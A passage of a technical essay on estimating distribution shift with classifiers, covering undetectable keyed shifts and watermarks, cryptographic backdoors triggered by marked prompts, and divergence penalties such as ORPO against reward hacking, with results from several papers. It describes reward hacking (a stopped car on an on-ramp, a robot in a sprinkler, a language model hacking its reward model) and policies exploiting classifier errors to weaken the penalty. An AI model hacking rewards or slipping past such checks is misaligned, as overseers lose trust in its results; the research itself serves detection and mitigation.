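Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, showed that calibration and the weaker condition on errors described above are enough, without multicalibration. This reduces ε⁶ to ε². For ε = 0.01, the leading factor falls from a trillion to ten thousand, ignoring constants. If we keep P and replace only Q, the power of ε falls from 12 to 4. That version suits base and selected distributions well, because Q̃ is then nearly the base distribution reweighted by the classifier's output. Dwork and Tankala have since included these results in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026).

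Dwork and Tankala's second theorem uses the same circuit size on both sides. It relies on a supersimulator, an efficient substitute for g that even much larger tests cannot distinguish from g. They let its size depend on P and Q, which avoids earlier arguments that seemed to rule this out but assumed a size fixed in advance. As in the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, accuracy can improve substantially at only a limited number of sizes, so there must be a size beyond which much larger tests detect little more. However, we cannot choose that size. For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, it can be anywhere from s to roughly 2^100 times s, ignoring a constant in the exponent, so the exact match may occur only for circuits too large to build.

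Marcussen and colleagues prove that the number of answers a test needs is proportional to one over the squared Hellinger distance between the closest pair of stand-ins. This squared distance is half the sum of (√P̃ − √Q̃)² over all outputs. If selection raises the share of answers that begin with a vowel from 50% to 51%, detecting the change reliably takes on the order of 10,000 answers. If selection instead adds a phrase that never appeared before to 1% of answers, a few hundred are enough, even though the best test on a single answer has the same advantage of 0.01 in both cases.

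Steinberger and Zhang (2026), in *Products of Distinguisher Hulls*, plot each small test's rate of outputting 1 under P against its rate under Q, rather than considering only the largest advantage. The region these points span shows how many selected answers a test can catch at each false-alarm rate. They prove that, within a tolerance η, the region for pairs of answers lies inside a suitable product of the regions for single answers, if the circuits for one of the two answers can be about 1/η² times as large.

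An auditor can't necessarily compute any of this. Steinberger and Zhang stress that their proof establishes that certain circuits exist but gives no efficient way to find them. The circuits can also contain any fixed information, including a key, so for keyed best-of-16 with a fixed key, the stand-ins are almost as far apart as P and Q, even though no auditor without the key could detect the difference.

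### Whether an undetectable shift matters

A classifier can detect only the differences that tests of its kind can detect, and if one-way functions exist, some distributions are far apart although no efficient test can distinguish them. Both claims seem right to me in substance. They imply that a small divergence estimate is relative to the observer, but not that every estimate is, as some people argue. If some test has an advantage of 0.5, the total variation distance is at least 0.5 for every observer.

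*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) defines the "fooling distance" between two distributions as the largest advantage that any test in a chosen class has in telling them apart. This equals total variation when the class contains every test. Checking whether 1,024-bit strings are uniform takes on the order of 2^512 samples under total variation. If the class is restricted to circuits of polynomial size, a polynomial number of samples is enough, although the computation may still be infeasible.

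Every construction above uses a seed or a key, but the earlier filter that keeps answers with an even number of properties has no key and is still invisible to many classifiers. This counts against the first premise of the opposing position, which is that such shifts require a secret or a deliberate design and so have little to do with ordinary selection. When a fixed filter does the selecting, a classifier that detects the shift certainly exists, because the filter itself is one, but an auditor still has to find it. *On the Pseudo-Mixing of Kac's Walk* (2026) defines a computational distance for a random walk, which has no key and no designer. Its tests are low-degree polynomials, which are much weaker than efficient algorithms in general, so the parallel is only partial.

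Shifts of this kind also arise unintentionally in everyday software. Programs usually sample from a language model with a pseudorandom generator. With a 128-bit seed, a program can give at most 2^128 different responses to a prompt. If the model's distribution has 1,000 bits of entropy, the program's output distribution is around 870 bits away from it. Many of these generators aren't designed to resist attack, but finding their flaws from text alone would be hard. This shift does no apparent harm, which supports the second premise.

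A shift that no efficient test can detect can't matter to an efficient judge of quality. If a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and the shift changes the average score by more than δ, then checking whether the score exceeds some threshold is a test that detects the shift with an advantage above δ. Efficiently processing the answers first doesn't make the shift detectable, because, as *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) notes, the test could include that processing. Christ and colleagues likewise conclude that an undetectable watermark leaves quality unchanged, but only if the definition of quality doesn't depend on the key.

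A harm might never occur under P but occur in one selected answer in 10,000. A judge who recognises it can distinguish the two distributions with an advantage of 0.0001, so the shift is detectable in the cryptographic sense. But no audit can establish a bound as small as the δ that cryptographers assume. Even if an audit found no classifier with an advantage above one percentage point, a harm 100 times as common could still be present. Someone who read 30,000 selected answers would have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer harm at least once, but would need to know what to look for.

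A keyed condition is a more serious problem for the premise. Suppose a publisher holds the key to the ten-bit watermark and rejects every manuscript that carries it. The publisher would reject about 0.1% of texts from the base model and all texts from the watermarked one. These rejections matter to the people who submitted the manuscripts, and the publisher's detector is an efficient judge. The premise therefore holds only for judges without the key.

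The condition can also be in the prompt. Christ and colleagues mention work from 2022 that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks. Suppose a model behaves exactly like its base except on prompts with a mark that only the keyholder can make. The two distributions agree on the auditor's prompts, so an estimate of zero is correct. But the harm may be obvious to any reader when the prompt is marked. If one ordinary prompt in a trillion carries the mark by chance, the probability that a million test prompts include one is about one in a million, while the keyholder can send a marked prompt at any time. The second premise fails here because the judge and the keyholder draw their prompts from different distributions.

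## Using the estimate to limit optimisation

An auditor estimates the shift after selection has finished, but a developer can also use the estimate during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a policy moves far from its base. An error in the estimate then changes what the policy learns.

The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking. When designers can't write down their true goal, they reward a proxy for it. In one traffic simulator, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained hard to maximise average speed learns to stop a car on the on-ramp, which speeds up highway traffic but leaves the cars behind the stopped one waiting indefinitely.

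Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Learned reward models can also be r-correlated proxies. If a model's mean squared error on base behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

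A policy acts over many steps, so P and Q are now distributions over states and actions instead of answers. P is the base policy's occupancy measure and Q is the trained policy's. An occupancy measure gives how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. A visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a visit 100 steps in counts 37% as much as one at the start. The average reward under a policy's occupancy measure is its return, up to a constant factor.

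As in the earlier glucose example, the developer knows the probability of every action but usually can't compute the occupancy measure, which also depends on the environment. So the developer has to estimate w by training a classifier on runs of the two policies.

### From proxy reward to true reward

The central theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues has a short proof. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P, and call the proxy A and the true reward B. Then A − rB has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under P. By the earlier chi-squared bound on the change in an average, the average of A − rB under Q is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Rearranging gives

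gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r,

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy.

Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.82 standard deviations. If the divergence is 20, the true reward could fall by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The theorem also requires that the trained policy only do things the base policy sometimes does, since otherwise the divergence would be infinite.

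The developer can make the right-hand side as large as possible by maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ². The theorem sets λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. This may achieve nothing, because for every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

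Penalising differences between action probabilities would be simpler, because the developer can compute those exactly, but small differences add up over a long run. In another of the paper's constructions, with γ = 0.99, the base policy leaves a good state for a bad one with probability 1% at each step, and a second policy does so with probability 2%. Their action distributions in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats, but the second policy spends a third less discounted time there. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state, so training favours the second policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any f-divergence between action distributions, and any increasing function used to scale it, there is a case where the penalised objective improves while the true reward falls.

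### Training the policy and the classifier in turn

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps.

1. Collect equal numbers of runs from the current policy and the base policy.
2. Train a classifier to tell the current policy's state–action pairs from the base policy's, by minimising the sum of its average log losses on the two sets. Its odds are the estimated ratio ŵ.
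3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of ŵ − 1 over the current policy's pairs.
4. Replace the proxy reward R of each pair with R′ = R − λ(ŵ − 1)/√χ̂², where χ̂² is the estimate from step 3.
5. Update the policy on R′ with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The adjustment in step 4 comes from differentiating the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of Q²/P, minus one. Raising Q slightly at one pair raises the divergence at a rate of 2w and its square root at a rate of w/√χ². Subtracting 1 from ŵ shifts every pair's reward equally, so it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. To penalise KL instead, the developer subtracts λ ln ŵ from the reward.

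Step 3 scores the classifier on its own training samples and doesn't correct for Z, so the resulting estimate is not a lower bound on the divergence, and an overconfident classifier can inflate it severely. The theorem requires an upper bound on the divergence, so its guarantee applies to the exact penalty but not to the estimated one.

Large ratios also make training unstable. Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty on each pair, because without clipping, numerical errors stopped their training runs. They also drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the divergence, which can discard the behaviour that matters. In the earlier example of a phrase found in 1% of selected answers, dropping the top 1% would remove almost all of a chi-squared divergence of 10,000.

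### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the training of a language model. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. They trained with five random seeds for each penalty and weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the classifier rows use both states and actions.

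| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Action-level KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Classifier-based KL penalty | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Classifier-based chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
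| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In glucose control, the action-level KL penalty prevented the collapse to −599.0 but left the policy slightly worse than its base. The classifier-based chi-squared penalty closed about 86% of the gap there between the base policy and one trained on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. Giving the classifier states without actions lowered the chi-squared result to −2.18 in traffic but raised it to −10.68 in the pandemic simulator.

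These figures are favourable because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight by its true reward, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. In glucose control, only three of the seven weights tried with the classifier-based chi-squared penalty beat the base policy. With λ = 0.0005, the true reward was −164.0, as expected from a penalty that is too weak.

The result at the largest weight, λ = σ, is more surprising. The proxy gain can never exceed σ√χ², so with an exact penalty it would be optimal to stay at the base policy. But the trained policies had a median true reward of −113.3, far below the base, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios or in policy training. In the other three environments with a classifier, policies trained with λ = σ did at least as well as the base.

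The language-model experiment needed no classifier. The state is just the prompt, which the policy can't influence, so the divergence between occupancy measures equals the divergence between answer distributions, and the models' own probabilities give the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues expect these two divergences to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. True reward, as scored by a larger reward model, was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 with no penalty. In one of the five KL seeds, the policy still hacked the reward, and its answers beat the base model's only 12% of the time. These results support chi-squared over KL but provide no evidence about classifiers.

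They also checked the classifier's accuracy directly in glucose control, where its output closely followed the exact log ratio. That check used only states, and the policy had already trained with the penalty. Such a policy should be fairly close to its base, and ratios are easiest to estimate when the two are close.

### A worst-case objective and longer classifier training

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation r. This is a max–min problem, in which the policy maximises what an imagined adversary minimises. The solution is easiest to see by splitting the true reward into rA plus √(1 − r²) times a part uncorrelated with the proxy. If the proxy gain is a, the average of the uncorrelated part can fall by at most √(χ² − a²). So

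gain in true reward ≥ r·a − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − a²).

In the earlier example, with a divergence of 5, this guarantees a gain of 1.0 standard deviations instead of 0.82. With a divergence of 20, the largest possible loss shrinks only from 0.85 to 0.80. The formula still requires the chi-squared divergence. Liu and colleagues estimate it with the same kind of classifier, except in small discrete environments, where they count visits.

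They prove that the average error of the estimated ratio under P shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The error can vanish with more data only if the classifier can represent the true ratio, since a classifier with too little capacity would leave some error however large the sample. An average under P is also a weak standard here. If 1% of the policy's behaviour almost never occurs under the base, and the classifier misses it completely, the average error rises by only about 0.01.

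Liu and colleagues found that, with the original ORPO code, the classifier's loss in the traffic environment stayed near 1.4 throughout training. A classifier that always outputs 50% has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing about how the two policies differed. They trained their own classifier for 200 passes over the data in each round, and its loss fell below 0.2. They measured this loss on training data, so some of the fall may be memorisation.

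The good traffic result is surprising because the classifier was nearly uninformative. Dividing by √χ̂² may partly explain it. If every ŵ − 1 is a hundredth of its correct value, so is the estimated divergence, and the division makes the penalty a tenth of its correct size instead of a hundredth. A classifier can also push training in the right direction when its estimate of the divergence is far too large or too small, as Rosca and colleagues found with normal distributions.

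The original method still produced policies that visited state–action pairs the base policy rarely or never visits. Training ORPO's classifier for longer, with nothing else changed, substantially reduced those visits and improved the worst-case reward. Max–min training improved the worst-case reward further, but Liu and colleagues compute that figure after excluding the runs where no guarantee holds, which are those where the policy visits pairs the base never visits.

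Liu and colleagues identify such pairs by the classifier's output going to infinity, so they would find none if the classifier missed them. They found none in the pandemic and glucose environments, where the classifier's outputs stayed small for every policy. They acknowledge that the classifier may have been undertrained or unable to capture rare events. Longer training hardly lowered its loss in these two environments, so they stopped early.

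### When no penalty weight works

Even exact ratios wouldn't help if the objective ranked policies badly. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested the objective's ranking in four gridworlds. For each one, they trained a safe policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and a desired policy on the true reward. Using the safe policy as the base, they checked whether the objective would rank the desired policy above the other two for any positive λ.

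The penalty weight λ must be small enough that the desired policy still beats the safe one, and large enough that the desired policy also beats the hack. Suppose the observed returns are 10 for the safe policy, 14 for the desired one and 30 for the hack, and their divergences from the base are 0, 2 and 4. The desired policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2, and beats the hack only if λ is above 8, so no value of λ works. If the hack is closer to the base than the desired policy is, raising λ increases the hack's advantage.

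The table shows the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable λ existed. Opryshko and colleagues turned each set of learned action values into a policy in two ways. The "soft" policy gives better actions higher probabilities, and the "greedy" policy takes the best action with 5% randomness.

| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
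| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty weight worked for any seed. A diamond earns 1 point per step, and the hack uses a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. A penalty strong enough to cancel that bonus also cancels the much smaller gain from better play.

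Opryshko and colleagues estimated the occupancy measures directly from 1,000 runs of each policy, without a classifier, so their results count against the objective, and a better density-ratio estimate wouldn't change them much. They were comparing ORPO's objective with their own method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. They considered only three fixed policies per seed, and a fourth might have beaten the safe one without hacking. The theorem also guarantees only that a policy with a positive bound improves on the base, not that the objective will favour the best policy.

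The choice of base policy may explain why Laidlaw and colleagues did so well on their tomato grid. They trained the base policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so very good behaviour was close to the base. A penalty on distance from the base suits that case much better than one with a mediocre base, where the improvements a developer wants may be as far from the base as the hacks are.

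### Optimising against the classifier

Training also pushes the policy towards behaviours whose ratios the classifier underestimates. Suppose two behaviours raise the proxy reward equally and both have a true ratio of 50, but the classifier estimates 50 for the first and 2 for the second. The penalty is 49 times as large for the first, so training moves the policy towards the second. A classifier that is accurate on average over everything the policy might do could therefore still be wrong about the behaviours the policy learns.

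This resembles the reviewers' objection to f-GAN, that a generator can lower its discriminator's bound without lowering the true divergence. Here the policy also gains proxy reward by lowering the estimate in this way. A low estimate weakens the penalty, which lets the policy move further into regions where the base policy supplies few samples and ratios are harder to estimate. In the example with r = 0.8, a developer who believed an estimate of 5 when the true divergence was 20 would expect a gain of at least 0.82 standard deviations but could get a loss of 0.85.

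The experiments support only part of this argument. Liu and colleagues showed that a poorly trained classifier lets the policy go where its base rarely goes, and that more training reduces the problem. A penalty that was too weak everywhere would have the same effect, so their results don't show that optimisation pushed the policy towards the classifier's particular errors. One could test this in an environment small enough to count visits by training two policies to the same true divergence, one against the classifier and one with exact ratios. If the classifier underestimated the divergence much more for the policy trained against it, that would show that the feedback exists. I suspect it does but was modest in these simulators, since the classifier-based penalty improved on the base policy in all four environments that used it. Stronger optimisation could make the effect worse.

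Anyone who can compute the proxy reward can detect a shift that raises it, so training does not favour the cryptographically undetectable shifts described earlier. The proxy gain also gives a check on the classifier, because the chi-squared divergence is at least a², where a is the gain in standard deviations. If the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations, the divergence is at least 4, so a classifier estimate of 1 must be too low, apart from sampling error. But this check covers only the part of the shift that shows up in the proxy, and the harm may lie in the rest.

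### Retraining, fresh classifiers and held-out audits

ORPO already retrains its classifier in every round, which works against the feedback. As the policy uses an overlooked behaviour more often, the training data includes more examples of it. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried updating the policy before the classifier, so that the penalty came from a slightly outdated classifier. This made little difference in most environments, but in the pandemic simulator the true reward fell from −10.68 to −11.51 and varied more between seeds. Retraining can't help if the classifier's inputs omit the relevant information or its design can't represent the ratio.

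A developer could also train new classifiers from scratch, with different architectures or inputs, and penalise each pair by the highest ratio any of them gives. If three classifiers each had a 20% chance of missing a behaviour, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. Classifiers with the same inputs and similar designs would tend to fail together, so the benefit could be much smaller. Taking the highest of several noisy ratios also overstates the divergence, which could suppress useful changes. Liu and colleagues tested longer training but not this remedy, so it is supported only by argument.

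A held-out audit keeps one classifier out of the training loop. After training ends, the auditor applies the earlier separate-sample procedure to new runs from both policies, splitting the data by run instead of by prompt. If the resulting bound is well above the estimate used in training, the penalty was too weak.

The audit loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the policy until it passes, because this optimises the policy against the audit classifier too. Even choosing the finished policy with the lowest audit result biases the reported bound downward, just as choosing the classifier with the highest bound biases it upward. Repeating the audit of the chosen policy on new runs removes the downward bias.

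A low result still can't provide the upper bound the theorem needs. Where people can recognise good outcomes, they can rate a random sample of the final policy's runs and compare the ratings with those for the base policy's runs. This measures the true reward without a density ratio, although a few hundred ratings would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.
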